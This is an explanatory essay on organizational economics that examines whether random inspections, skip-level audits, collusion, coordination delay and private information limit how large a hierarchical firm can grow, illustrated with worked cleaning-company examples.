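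This is good evidence against a large difference. When planning the trial, the researchers expected surprise visits to double the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent. But the result is also consistent with the restaurant studies. A 21 percent increase, as in Las Vegas, would raise a failure rate of 3.5 percent by only 0.7 percentage points, which is close to what the trial found and well within its margin of error. With so few failures and only 23 hospitals, the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size.

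The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the organizers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have chosen not to prepare, but they could not confirm that any had. In terms of the deterrence condition, the loss when caught was close to zero, so neither the probability nor the timing of checks should have mattered much. But a pilot study in two Australian accreditation programmes, the only earlier test that Ehlers and colleagues know of, indicated that more organizations would fall below the threshold if surveyors came at short notice.

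Supporters of unannounced surveys also hope that hospitals will meet the standards all year round if they never know when surveyors will come. The Danish trial could not test this, because it surveyed each hospital only once, and the hospitals in the unannounced group did not know beforehand that their visit would be unannounced.

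## Can the top keep order by inspecting lower levels directly?

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, every surprise visit comes from the layer just above, so if one manager stops working, the checks beneath her stop too. The owner could rely less on this chain by sometimes making a skip-level inspection, which is a check on someone more than one layer below her, such as a cleaner.

*Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision*, a student paper (Xiong, 2022), describes a 1987 economic model by Bohn in which each supervisor can divide her time between lower supervisors and ordinary workers. Bohn proved that there is a single best way to divide everyone's time.

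### A fixed number of checks

Suppose the owner can make 50 checks a month and chooses cleaners at random. With 125 cleaners, each has a 0.4 chance of a visit. With 625 the chance is 0.08, and with 3,125 it is 0.016.

Suppose also that a cleaner who is caught idle loses 20 times what she gains by idling. The deterrence condition then requires a checking probability of at least 1/20. Fifty checks provide that for up to 1,000 cleaners, so they are enough for 625 but not for 3,125.

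| Cleaners | Checking probability with 50 checks | Checks needed for a probability of 0.05 | Loss needed with 50 checks, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 625 | 0.08 | 32 | 12.5 |
| 3,125 | 0.016 | 157 | 62.5 |
| 15,625 | 0.0032 | 782 | 312.5 |

When checks are rare, the owner needs to impose a larger loss on cleaners caught shirking, but she may not be able to. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, a cleaner can lose only her wage, her effort costs her 1, and she brings in 7. The owner cannot afford a wage above 7, so she must check each cleaner with a probability of at least 1/7. Her 50 checks can then deter at most 350 cleaners from shirking, and at that size wages use up all the revenue.

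An owner who supervises everyone alone runs into the same limit. Skipping layers lets her check workers at the bottom of the company, but it doesn't give her more time. Her checks also add little to the supervisors' own once the company is large. If each cleaner already has a 0.2 chance of a visit from her supervisor, 50 checks by the owner raise the cleaner's chance of at least one visit to 0.52 in a company with 125 cleaners, but only to 0.213 in one with 3,125.

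*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) proved a version of this for crowdsourcing, where an organizer assigns small tasks to many workers, such as students who grade each other's homework. If only the organizer checks, the number of workers she must check grows in proportion to the total.

A growing company therefore needs more checkers. If an inspector can also make 50 checks a month, 3,125 cleaners need four inspectors and 15,625 need sixteen. Somebody has to check that the inspectors make their visits. The owner can do this herself for up to 1,000 inspectors, enough to cover a million cleaners, if checking an inspector takes no longer than checking a cleaner and the inspectors have as much to lose. Beyond that, she needs inspectors of inspectors, as in Calvo and Wellisz's hierarchy.

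### Redoing a supervisor's inspections

Skip-level inspection is more useful as a test of supervisors. If a supervisor reports that an office was clean, the owner can visit it and check the report. One visit provides evidence about both the cleaner and the supervisor, as long as the owner arrives before the office's condition changes.

A supervisor could stay in her car and report that all 40 offices on her list are clean. If one office in ten is dirty, each inspection the owner redoes has a 10 percent chance of exposing her. Redoing one inspection a month is enough to deter her if she would lose 20 times as much when caught as she gains by shirking. If only one office in a hundred is dirty, the owner has to redo six a month. Better cleaners therefore make it harder to tell a careful supervisor from one who never looks.

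The owner could instead plant a fault and see whether the supervisor reports it. Crowdsourcing firms similarly test workers with tasks whose answers the firms already know. De Alfaro and colleagues object that such tasks take a lot of work to prepare, and that workers can identify them by comparing notes.

Testing supervisors also lets the owner cover a larger workforce in the same time, because there are fewer supervisors than cleaners. But if each supervisor oversees five cleaners, 3,125 cleaners need 625 supervisors, and 50 checks give each supervisor only a 0.08 chance of being tested. Even if a test always caught a supervisor who had not looked, the owner would reach her limit at 1,000 supervisors and 5,000 cleaners.

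De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this limit by having every layer test the one below. In their scheme, everyone evaluates things. Applied to the cleaning company, it would work like this:

1. Each inspector at the bottom inspects five offices.
2. An inspector one layer up is responsible for five of these people. She picks one office at random from each person's list, inspects it herself and compares the results.
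3. An inspector in the next layer does the same with the five offices that she inspected, and so on up to the owner.

The owner makes only five inspections, however large the company is. In each, she visits an office that people in every layer below her have also inspected. The total amount of checking still grows with the company, but other people do the extra work. With 3,125 inspectors at the bottom, the layers between them and the owner contain another 780 people, about a quarter as many.

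Inspectors know that a superior will redo one of their five inspections, but not which one, so they have to take care over all of them. If the two results differ, the inspector pays a penalty, C. Let ε be the highest error rate the owner will accept, k the number of inspections each person makes, and f(e) the effort it takes to keep the error rate on one inspection down to e. Everyone keeps her error rate below ε if

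C ≥ k × |f′(ε)| / (1 − 2ε)

Here |f′(ε)| is the effort an inspector saves per inspection, per unit increase in her probability of error, when she becomes slightly less careful. Dividing by 1 − 2ε accounts for errors by her superior, who may penalize a correct answer or make the same mistake she did. The penalty must be 1.25 times what it would be if superiors never erred when ε is 0.1, and five times as large when ε is 0.4. The required penalty grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

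The formula does not include the number of layers. The owner is accurate, which gives the people just below her a reason to be accurate, which gives the next layer a reason, and so on down. If the owner did all the checking herself, the formula would instead divide by the probability of being checked. With 50 checks and 3,125 people, the penalty would have to be 62.5 times as large as it would be if everyone were certain to be checked.

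The scheme needs tasks whose answers someone else can verify, and people must know which layer they are in. Suppose they do not know their layer, and everyone gives the same answer to every task without looking at it. A person who goes along with this risks a penalty only if the owner herself redoes one of that person's tasks. With 3,905 people and five checks by the owner, the chance of that is about 0.1 percent. A person who does the work and gives a different answer will almost certainly contradict a superior who did not look. Everyone is therefore better off not looking. Knowing the layers prevents this, because the five people at the top know that the owner will check them.

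A person does not need to know who their superior is, and de Alfaro and colleagues see a benefit in keeping this secret, since the two might otherwise contact each other and agree on answers. An ordinary company can hardly hide who reports to whom.

### Judging supervisors by the work below them

A superior can check a supervisor's work by repeating her inspections and comparing the results with her reports. Often, though, she leaves no reports, and the superior cannot observe how hard she supervised. In the model that Mookherjee attributes to Datta's *On Control Losses in Hierarchies*, the firm judges her by auditing the workers below her.

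The following invented figures show how this changes the deterrence condition. Suppose an office is dirty 5 percent of the time if its supervisor works and 70 percent of the time if she does not. Her manager audits one office under her with probability 1/5, and withholds her wage, w, if it is dirty. Supervising costs her an effort of 1, so she works if

(1/5) × (0.70 − 0.05) × w ≥ 1

The lowest wage that motivates the supervisor to work is about 7.7. It would be 5 if the manager could see her effort directly. The company pays more because a dirty office is imperfect evidence of idleness. An idle supervisor may keep her pay by luck, and a hard-working one may lose hers because of someone else's mistake.

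This extra cost does not by itself limit the company's size. The owner can copy the arrangement into every layer, as in Calvo and Wellisz's proof, as long as hiring is still profitable at the higher wage and audits are just as informative about people higher up. In the example, the gap between 5 and 70 percent must not shrink. It stays the same if all of an idle manager's supervisors become idle too, because the offices under her are then as dirty as those under an idle supervisor. But if some of her supervisors keep working, or if offices are often dirty even when she does her job, an audit at the bottom is less informative about her, and her superior would have to audit more offices or pay her more.

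*On Control Losses in Hierarchies* suggests that a growing firm may find it easier to avoid control loss when supervisory effort is not directly visible. However, unlimited growth depends on honest audits, and Datta gives an example in which collusion limits the firm's size.

### Supervisors with overlapping areas

All the models Datta discusses give each employee a single boss. Tsumagari dropped this assumption in a 1999 working paper, *Supervision and Firm Structure*, by giving supervisors overlapping areas.

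Suppose a company cleans office buildings around a ring road, and a supervisor lives between each pair of neighbouring buildings and inspects both. Each building then has two supervisors, whose reports the company can compare. If one invents her reports while the other does her rounds, they will eventually disagree about a dirty office. When the company wins a contract for another building, it adds one more supervisor. Each supervisor's reports can still be compared with those of her two neighbours, and nobody is more levels below the top than before.

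Mookherjee reports that even collusion does not limit the size of this kind of firm. The firm grows wider rather than adding layers, so losses do not build up from one layer to the next.

Agreement between neighbours is weaker evidence than agreement with an owner who is known to be careful, because two supervisors who both report "clean" without looking will also match. De Alfaro and colleagues point to this problem in peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for agreeing with each other. In some of these methods, people earn more by all giving the same meaningless answer than by telling the truth. A company that relies on comparing reports therefore needs some way to rule this out, such as having the owner verify a few supervisors' work herself.

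In Xiong's model, where workers can pay bribes, adding a second supervisor to watch the same worker is always worth the cost. Adding someone to verify the first supervisor's reports is worth the cost only in some cases, and adding a further level of verification above that person never is.

### When overseers must pay to learn the truth

In the work discussed so far, a superior could mostly find out what happened just by inspecting. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015), a draft with some proofs still missing, studies overseers who may prefer not to find out. Its example is government, where voters are at the top of a long chain of ministers and officials. The model has one person at each level, so it concerns the length of a hierarchy and not its total size.

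An official at the bottom chooses between high and low effort, and conditions may be good or bad. Suppose that with high effort her policy succeeds 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in bad ones. An overseer can pay to investigate, and may then learn both the conditions and the official's effort. The overseer's only power is to keep or dismiss the person directly below her. Voters cannot investigate, but they see whether the policy succeeded and who dismissed whom, and then decide whether to keep the top overseer.

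With a single overseer, no wage is high enough to get the official to work hard in both good and bad conditions. The overseer will take the trouble to investigate only if what she learns helps her keep her own job, so the voters have to reward her for decisions that match the outcome. Her best choice is then to keep the official if success is likely and dismiss the official if failure is likely. In bad conditions failure is likely even with high effort, so working hard cannot save the official's job.

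A second overseer can solve this problem. The voters judge her by whether her decision about the first overseer matches the outcome, and they ignore how the first overseer treated the official. The second overseer keeps the first only after learning that the official worked hard in good conditions. The first overseer has a reason to investigate, because the second is more likely to learn the truth if the first has learned it. But the first overseer's decision about the official no longer affects her own job, so she can reward effort in all conditions.

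This solution looks fragile. The first overseer loses her job whenever conditions are bad, even if she and the official both did everything right. She also does equally well whether or not she rewards effort, so even a slight fondness for the official could undo the arrangement.

Beyond two overseers, the length of the chain does not change how much effort the voters can obtain, provided they pay everyone enough, but it does change how much they have to pay. The overseer just below the top keeps her job in only one of the two conditions, good or bad. If the voters add someone above the top overseer, the same overseer can keep her job in both, which halves the wage she needs if the two conditions are equally likely. A longer chain can then be cheaper if the new overseer can investigate easily. With wages fixed, an extra overseer may also raise the official's effort, or reduce it if the extra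 overseer is paid too little to make her investigate.

No chain of overseers works if the outcome is too easy to guess. If high effort succeeded 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 60 percent in bad ones, the top overseer could bet on success without investigating, and the voters could not get high effort in both conditions. Overseers who see the outcome before they decide do not investigate at all.

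Landa and Le Bihan also find that a superior who can discover the truth without her subordinate's help may weaken the subordinate's incentive to investigate. The subordinate's job depends on what her superior learns, so the subordinate's own work matters less if the superior can learn it anyway. The overseers in this model never compare findings, so the result may not count against skip-level inspection when they do. In de Alfaro and colleagues' scheme, the superior inspects independently and can expose a careless subordinate by comparing their results.

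## Which later models find a limit to size even with random supervision?

In Calvo and Wellisz's proof, a manager affects output only by getting the people below her to work, and supervisors always report what they find. Later economists dropped one of these assumptions. Qian let managers' effort affect output directly, while Tirole and Datta let supervisors make deals with the people they check. Either change can make a large firm less profitable, but limits its size only under further conditions.

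### Managers whose effort counts directly

Qian's model, as set out in Funaba's *Efficiency Wages in a Hierarchy* (1995), keeps random supervision. The firm's capital, such as its equipment, fixes the number of production workers, N. The owner chooses the number of layers and, for each layer, the span and the required effort, from 0 to 1. As in the all-or-nothing version of Calvo and Wellisz's model, an employee whose supervisor has a span of s is checked with probability 1/s, and loses her whole wage if caught doing less than the required effort, a. The lowest wage that makes her comply is therefore s × g(a), where g(a) is the disutility of that effort.

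The difference lies in output. Managers produce something called "managerial effectiveness", which the layer below needs for its own work. Each layer passes on what it received, multiplied by its own effort. With T layers of employees, output is

B × N × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T

where a₁ is the effort of the top layer, a_T is the effort of the workers, and B is what each worker would produce if everyone worked fully. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, only a_T would appear. A supervisor who works 95 percent of the week now takes 5 percent off everything produced below her, as in Williamson's formula. If everyone works at 0.95, the firm gets 0.77 of its potential output with five layers, 0.60 with ten and 0.36 with twenty.

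Qian found that both effort and wages fall from the top of the best hierarchy to the bottom. The owner gains more from extra effort at the top because a careless manager reduces the output of everyone below her, while a careless cleaner reduces only her own. As the hierarchy grows without any improvement in technology, effort and wages fall for workers and rise for top managers.

Goubko and Mishin report that the best span is always greater than *e*, about 2.72. Narrow spans allow frequent checks and therefore low wages, but they require more managers. If effort is all-or-nothing, a span of *e* gives the lowest wage bill. When each layer also loses some output, the owner prefers wider spans and fewer layers. The figure is exactly *e* because Qian treated the layers as continuous. With whole layers, a span of two gives the lowest wage bill in the all-or-nothing case.

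### Does Qian's model limit the size of a firm?

According to Mookherjee, if people can only work fully or not at all, everyone in the best hierarchy works fully, nothing is lost between layers, and the firm can grow without limit, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model. If full effort is infinitely burdensome, everyone falls short of it, and Mookherjee concludes that the losses then multiply until revenue vanishes, which limits the firm's size. Goubko and Mishin, however, say Qian proved that profit keeps rising with size, though by less and less, and that control loss therefore cannot stop a firm from growing.

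The equations, as Funaba gives them, support Goubko and Mishin on whether profit rises. Mookherjee's argument works only if effort stays some fixed distance below 1 in every layer. An infinite cost of full effort does not ensure this, because senior managers can still get closer to 1 as the firm grows without reaching it. Qian found that they do work harder in larger hierarchies. If their effort approaches 1 fast enough, the product of everyone's effort never approaches zero.

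The cleaning company, with a span of five and B equal to 7, illustrates this. Suppose that working at 90 percent costs a person 0.5, and that halving the shortfall from full effort doubles the cost. Working at 95 percent then costs 1, working at 97.5 percent costs 2, and full effort is impossible. The owner could require 95 percent from everyone, or she could require 90 percent from cleaners, 95 percent from their supervisors, 97.5 percent from the next layer, and so on up.

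| Layers of employees | Output kept, everyone at 95% | Profit per cleaner | Output kept, shortfall halves each layer up | Profit per cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.65 | 90% | 3.80 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.32 | 86% | 2.49 |
| 5 | 77% | −0.83 | 82% | 1.60 |
| 10 | 60% | −2.06 | 81% | 1.53 |
| 20 | 36% | −3.74 | 81% | 1.52 |

If everyone works at 95 percent effort, the company loses money from the third layer on. If effort instead rises toward the top, profit per cleaner levels off at about 1.52, and total profit grows without limit because each new layer multiplies the number of cleaners by five. The company can afford the higher wages at the top because few people receive them.

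In the example, the company can grow without limit only if its top managers work at nearly full effort. With ten layers, those just below the owner must work at 99.98 percent of full effort, and they earn 512 times as much as a cleaner. If nobody can do better than 99 percent at any wage, Mookherjee's conclusion holds, because every further layer loses at least another 1 percent. But the company could still have more than 30 layers before it lost money, as in Williamson's model with a 1 percent loss. The ceiling on effort would have to be much lower to limit firms of realistic size.

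Profit rises in Qian's version because a worker always brings in more than she earns. The owner raises the required effort until a little more would cost as much in wages as it brings in. At that point, a worker's output is worth s × a × g′(a), where g′(a) is the rate at which the cost of effort rises, and her wage is s × g(a). The output is worth more because a × g′(a) is greater than g(a) if the cost of effort starts at zero and gets steeper.

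This step depends on treating the layers as continuous, which makes an extra worker cost only her own wage. With whole layers, she also takes some of her supervisor's time away from her colleagues. Their wages must rise to make up for the rarer checks, and these increases add up to her own wage. Profit then rises only if a × g′(a) is more than twice g(a). *Optimal Organizational Hierarchies in Firms* (Mishin, 2007) cites work by Van Zandt on whether the continuous approximation is valid. The example in the table uses whole layers, so its growth does not rely on the approximation.

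An owner may also stop expanding while profit is still rising, because profit here is what remains after wages but before paying for capital. Each new worker needs equipment, and if each adds less profit than the last, the added profit may eventually not cover the cost of that equipment. In the example, unlimited growth is profitable after equipment costs only if equipment costs less than about 1.52 per cleaner. Goubko and Mishin's statement that control loss cannot limit growth is therefore too strong.

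*Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*, by Meagher, later extended this line of work by letting the firm choose its size. He predicts that better information technology produces larger hierarchies, and finds support in published histories of the modern corporation. In *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies* (2017), Chen and Suen also let the firm choose its number of layers, using a version of Calvo and Wellisz's model. They assume that each extra worker adds less output than the last, so a limit to size in their version need not come from supervision.

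### What managers do besides supervise

Mookherjee objects that Qian's model assumes the losses between layers without explaining them. If managers only supervise, their effort should matter only through its effect on their subordinates' effort, which the formula already includes.

One answer is that managers also plan and coordinate. Mookherjee quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler, who described executives as allocating tasks and providing the equipment and materials for them. If a supervisor sends her team to the wrong building or forgets to order detergent, their hard work is wasted. Funaba includes something like this in his simplified model, where managers spend part of their time supervising and the rest producing an input for the layer below.

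This explains why managers' effort might affect output directly, but not why the losses would multiply. They multiply only if nobody lower down can make up for a manager's lapse. But cleaners who run out of detergent can buy some, and a supervisor who knows her buildings may do well under a regional manager who plans badly. Losses are more likely to multiply where each stage of the work depends on the one before and mistakes are hard to correct.

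Even close dependence between people's work may not keep a firm small. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* models production in which one person's shirking can do great damage. If the owner can monitor what each person produces, the firm tends to be large, and may even be larger than it would be without incentive problems. Incentive problems can make the firm smaller only if the owner can monitor nothing but the team's combined output.

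### When supervisors hide what they find

Unannounced inspections achieve little if the worker can bribe the inspector. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. The owner sees only that the goods have arrived. If side payments are impossible, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the reports. If side payments are possible, the engineer reports few faults whatever she finds, and the two share the worker's extra pay. The reports are then worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

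The result is this stark because the owner has no other information. If she heard from dissatisfied customers, for example, she could make the engineer's pay depend on their complaints.

Tirole expects that most side payments do not involve money. He cites a 1963 book by the sociologist Michel Crozier on a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that it was very hard to get information from them about their own workshops. Long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain, which Tirole sees as a reason for organizations to use outside consultants, move officials between posts, and rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors less to decide.

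In Tirole's 1986 version, as Mookherjee describes it, an owner employs a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The agent knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the owner does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, which she can hide but not forge.

As an invented example, suppose cleaning a set of offices takes five days' effort in a bad week and four in a good one, and each day costs the cleaner 1. An owner who cannot tell the weeks apart must pay 5 every week to get the offices cleaned, so the cleaner gains 1 in good weeks. If the supervisor proves that the week was good, the owner can pay 4. The cleaner would so give the supervisor up to 1 to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse.

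The owner can offer the supervisor a bonus of 1 whenever she produces proof of a good week. If she finds such proof in 30 percent of weeks, the bonus averages 0.3 a week, and the owner can cut her salary by the same amount. A supervisor who does not mind risk will accept this, and collusion then costs the owner nothing. But most people prefer a steady income, so the owner usually has to pay her extra to accept the uncertainty.

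She can also reduce what the cleaner gains by lying. If she asks for only 60 percent of the offices in a bad week and pays 3, a cleaner who passes off a good week as a bad one does 2.4 days' work for that pay and gains only 0.6. A smaller bonus is enough to keep the supervisor honest, but 40 percent of the offices stay dirty in bad weeks.

Tirole's hierarchy has only three levels, so it shows that collusion is costly but not that collusion limits the firm's size. If the same bonus deterred collusion in every layer and hiring remained profitable, the owner could repeat the arrangement in each new layer, as in Calvo and Wellisz's proof. Collusion can limit the firm's size only if it becomes harder to deter as the firm grows.

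Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which firm size is limited even with random supervision. The firm audits workers to judge their supervisors. Spans of control are limited, so the firm can grow only by adding layers. The risk that audit reports from successive layers will contradict each other deters collusion, but contradictions become less likely as the firm grows.

One way this could happen is that audits rarely cover the same work. Suppose two people in successive layers each audit five offices, chosen independently at random from all those under a manager. The chance that they have at least one office in common is 71 percent if there are 25 offices, 19 percent if there are 125, 4 percent if there are 625, and 0.8 percent if there are 3,125. If a false report is always exposed when both people audit the same office, and never otherwise, the penalty needed to deter a bribe rises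 from 1.4 times the bribe with 25 offices to about 125 times with 3,125. An employer who can only withhold wages soon cannot impose a large enough penalty.

In this illustration, the owner could solve the problem by telling the higher auditor to choose an office from the lower auditor's list, as in de Alfaro and colleagues' scheme. How the firm assigns audits therefore matters as much as the possibility of bribery. Tsumagari's overlapping supervisors also avoid the problem, because each keeps the same neighbours however large the firm becomes. Mookherjee thinks collusion is probably important in explaining why larger organizations tend to be less productive, but he also thinks economists still lack a workable model in which collusion determines a firm's size.

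### When does the cost of control grow too fast?

Goubko and Mishin's own model assumes honest supervisors and, like Qian's, multiplies effort across layers. They add that a manager's job gets harder as the number of people below her increases, including those she does not oversee directly. Her cost of keeping the same degree of control grows with the size of her unit raised to the power λε. The parameter λ measures how fast her workload grows with the unit, and is lower if the problems she handles are standardized. The parameter ε measures how fast her costs grow with her workload, and is lower for abler managers.

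If λε is greater than 1, profit rises and then falls as the workforce grows, so the firm has a best size. If λε is less than 1, there may be no limit. Goubko and Mishin state the condition using a different exponent, αβ, which describes how a manager's pay rises with the size of her unit in the best hierarchy. The two exponents are always on the same side of 1.

With a span of five, each manager has five times as many people below her as a manager one layer down, but there are only a fifth as many managers. If the pay exponent is 0.3, she earns 1.62 times as much, so her layer costs about a third as much as the one below, and management costs per worker level off as the firm adds layers. If the exponent is 1.1, she earns 5.87 times as much, so her layer costs 17 percent more than the one below, and management costs per worker grow without bound.

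The exponent also determines where control is weakest. When it is below 1, managers of larger units lose less control, as in the example where effort rises towards the top. When it is above 1, they lose more, so the worst losses affect the most people.

Goubko and Mishin cite evidence that the exponent for managers' pay in real firms is between 0.2 and 0.4. At those values, a manager with ten times as many people below her earns between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much. This suggests that real firms fall in the case where size may have no limit, though Goubko and Mishin say that reasonable values of the parameters allow either case. In their model, pay exactly compensates the manager for doing the job, whereas real pay also reflects ability and bargaining power. The evidence also comes from firms of existing sizes, and the exponent could be higher in much larger ones, though it would have to be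 at least two and a half times as high to reach 1.

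## What could limit the size of a hierarchy other than control loss?

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, an owner who earns more by supervising than by cleaning should keep adding layers forever. If the whole economy worked this way, one company would do all the work. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, asks why the largest companies have a few hundred thousand employees rather than 10 million or 100 million.

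Managers' pay does not explain a limit on the size of a hierarchy, as the cleaning company's wage bill showed. According to Goubko and Mishin, Beckmann proved in 1960 that administrative costs rise roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, given a minimum span and a maximum pay gap between layers. The number of managers also grows roughly in proportion to the firm's size. If every manager has r subordinates, n workers need (n − 1)/(r − 1) managers, a formula that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives for a production line. With a span of five, that is about one manager for every four workers, however large the firm.

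### Why not leave the parts alone?

Williamson later posed the puzzle without relying on supervision. Suppose two cleaning companies merge, and the new owner lets both carry on as before, stepping in only when that clearly pays, for example by lending one company's idle van to the other. The merged firm would do at least as well as the two separate ones, and sometimes better. After enough such mergers, one firm would run everything. Since firms do have limits, Holmstrom and Tirole infer that this "selective intervention" is not always feasible.

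According to Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Williamson's own explanation is that senior managers cannot credibly promise to leave their subordinates alone. An owner has the right to decide whatever a contract does not cover. If one of the merged companies has a very good year, the owner might charge it for head-office costs and so reduce its manager's bonus. A manager who expects this has less reason to look for new contracts. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, summarize Williamson's further argument that managers on incentive pay may misuse the firm's assets and manipulate its accounts, so the firm has to spend more on monitoring them.

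Surprise inspections could catch a manager who neglects her vans, but they could not hold the owner to her promise, because the inspectors work for her. It is unclear how serious this problem is. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, questions Williamson's claim, and Klein notes that economists disagree about both what the claim means and whether it is right. An owner who often broke her word would have trouble keeping good managers, which gives her some reason to keep it.

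### Delay and overload

In 1934 Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm cannot expand its capacity to coordinate along with everything else. Each decision has to take account of all the others, so it must "pass through a single brain".

A hierarchy reduces the mental load on its members by giving them fewer links to maintain. If 100 people all talk to each other, they have 4,950 separate links, while a tree in which everyone but the person at the top has one superior has only 99. Bolton and Dewatripont developed a theory of this kind in 1994, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AI agents trained to build organizations. Early in training, a chief executive agent typically had every specialist report to it. Later it hired a lead developer to build the first version of a computer game for others to extend. But a tree does not limit the total amount of communication, and an agent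 in the middle can still receive more messages than it can handle.

Hiring more people to process information helps only up to a point, because somebody has to combine their results. If a clerk can merge two reports into one each day, a firm with 1,024 branches needs at least ten days to combine one report from each branch, and a firm with a million branches needs at least twenty, however many clerks they employ.

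Keren and Levhari (1983) assume in *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs* that output falls as coordination takes longer. They find that average costs eventually rise with size under "reasonable, though not all, conditions". Radner studied a similar model in 1993. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, criticize both models for forcing a larger firm to process more data for every decision.

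Van Zandt and Radner model a firm that must forecast the total demand of its branches in each period and can choose which data to use. Incentive problems play no part. If demand at each branch moves independently, a large firm cannot gain by copying several small ones, because the divisions' forecasts would be out of date by the time headquarters had added them up. As the firm grows, its forecasts become hardly better than forecasts made without recent information. But if one trend drives demand everywhere, and a larger firm can tolerate proportionally larger errors, it can scale up a small firm's forecast without extra delay, and its average costs fall with size. Delay therefore limits a firm's size only if its decisions depend on recent information from many different places.

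Headquarters can also leave some decisions to lower offices, which have fresher information. In Van Zandt (2002), *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, each office divides resources among the units directly below it. The value of its work is

σ² × (s − 1) × b^L

where σ² measures how volatile conditions are, s is the office's span, L is the age of its information, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when conditions change faster.

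In an invented example, every office has a span of five, costs 10 to run, and would produce work worth 40 if its information were completely fresh. Each layer adds a delay that removes 30 percent of the remaining value. An office is then worth 28 in the lowest layer, 19.6 in the next, 13.7 in the third, and 9.6 in the fourth. An office in the fourth layer costs more than it is worth, so separate firms with 125 branches each do better than a merged one. If conditions change faster and each layer removes 40 percent, an office in the third layer is worth only 8.6, and the best firm has 25 branches.

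In this model, delay and wages together limit the size of the firm. If managers worked for nothing, every additional layer would be worth having despite the delay, because even old information has some value.

Random supervision would not remove it. Checks can speed up an office where people are idle, but the offices in this model are slow even though everyone is working. Inspections also produce reports that somebody has to read.

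Layers can distort information as well as delay it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models institutions in which many people judge a policy's results and their collective judgment changes the policy. A large population that decides by simple majority can overreact, so that policy swings back and forth. Dividing people into layered groups prevents this, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. But signals from below weaken exponentially with the number of layers. In one example, 27 people vote in groups of three, and each group passes up only its majority view. Eight people can then outvote the other nineteen even though nobody has shirked or lied, so an inspector would find nothing to correct.

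### Scarce talent and knowledge

Robert Lucas's 1978 theory treats a firm as a manager and the people she manages. More able managers should run larger firms, but each extra worker spreads a manager's ability more thinly, until the next worker would produce more under someone else. Sherwin Rosen's 1982 model, which Goubko and Mishin summarize, also puts more able managers in charge of larger firms, and it lets people differ in how good they are at each level of the hierarchy.

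Holmstrom and Tirole object that theories of this type do not solve the puzzle of selective intervention. These theories explain why a manager should not oversee too many people herself, but not why one owner could not buy several firms and keep all their managers.

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge in hierarchies, workers solve the easy problems and pass the harder ones up, so that experts spend their time only where workers need them. Suppose each cleaner meets ten problems a week and can solve eight. An expert who can answer 40 questions a week can then support 20 cleaners. A random check might catch a cleaner who passes up problems she could have solved herself, but she still wouldn't know how to remove a stain she had never seen before. If training let each cleaner solve nine of the ten problems, the expert could support 40 cleaners.

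AI could change the arrangement by solving some of the workers' problems. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a model of this kind in which the best span first falls and then rises as AI automates more of the workers' tasks. Under some conditions, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of workers who can handle everything.

Attention is also scarce at headquarters. Libgober (2026), in *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*, studies a headquarters that must keep track of many tasks that differ in kind but not in difficulty. With larger teams, headquarters has fewer things to follow, but team members adapt less well to local conditions. The best team size falls when headquarters can pay attention to more and rises when technology makes the organization's environment simpler. The model holds the number of tasks fixed, so it predicts the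 shape of an organization but not how large it can grow.

### Private information and lobbying

A branch manager usually knows better than the owner how cheaply her branch could do its work, so she can overstate the cost and keep the difference. In a 1990 draft, McAfee and McMillan show that the owner can recover part of that difference by paying the manager less than the full value of what she adds, but the firm then operates inefficiently. The published version, *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1995), argues that private information costs more when more layers separate the person who has it from the person who decides. A long hierarchy needs surplus profit to function, so it may not survive in a competitive industry.

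Suppose each layer adds 5 percent to what the owner must pay for work that costs 100. She pays 116 with three layers, 122 with four and 163 with ten. If rivals with fewer layers charge 120, she cannot afford a fourth layer.

Independent suppliers also know more about their costs than their customers do, and they charge higher prices because of it. Private information therefore limits the size of firms only if it costs more inside a long hierarchy than between separate companies.

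Random checks could reduce this cost. If an auditor can find out how long a job took, occasional audits can deter a manager from overstating it, under the same condition as for shirking. But the owner often needs to know what the branch could have done. An auditor who finds a clean floor after four hours' work cannot easily tell whether a better method would have taken three.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described a different expense, which they called influence costs. People inside a firm spend time trying to sway decisions in their own favour, and the firm spends money and effort on rules to restrain them. A division manager might devote a day a week to arguing for a larger budget. She may work hard and say nothing false, choosing only the facts that help her, so an inspection would not expose her. Headquarters could refuse to listen, but it would then miss information it needs to intervene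 usefully. The theory's weak point, as Rasmusen and Zenger observe, is that it does not explain why these costs should rise with the firm's size.

### Incentives in large teams

Rasmusen and Zenger offer a reason why incentives might become more expensive as a team grows. In their model, the employer sees only the team's total output, which varies partly by chance, and punishes everyone if it falls below a threshold. Total output varies more by chance in a larger team, so one person's shirking is harder to detect.

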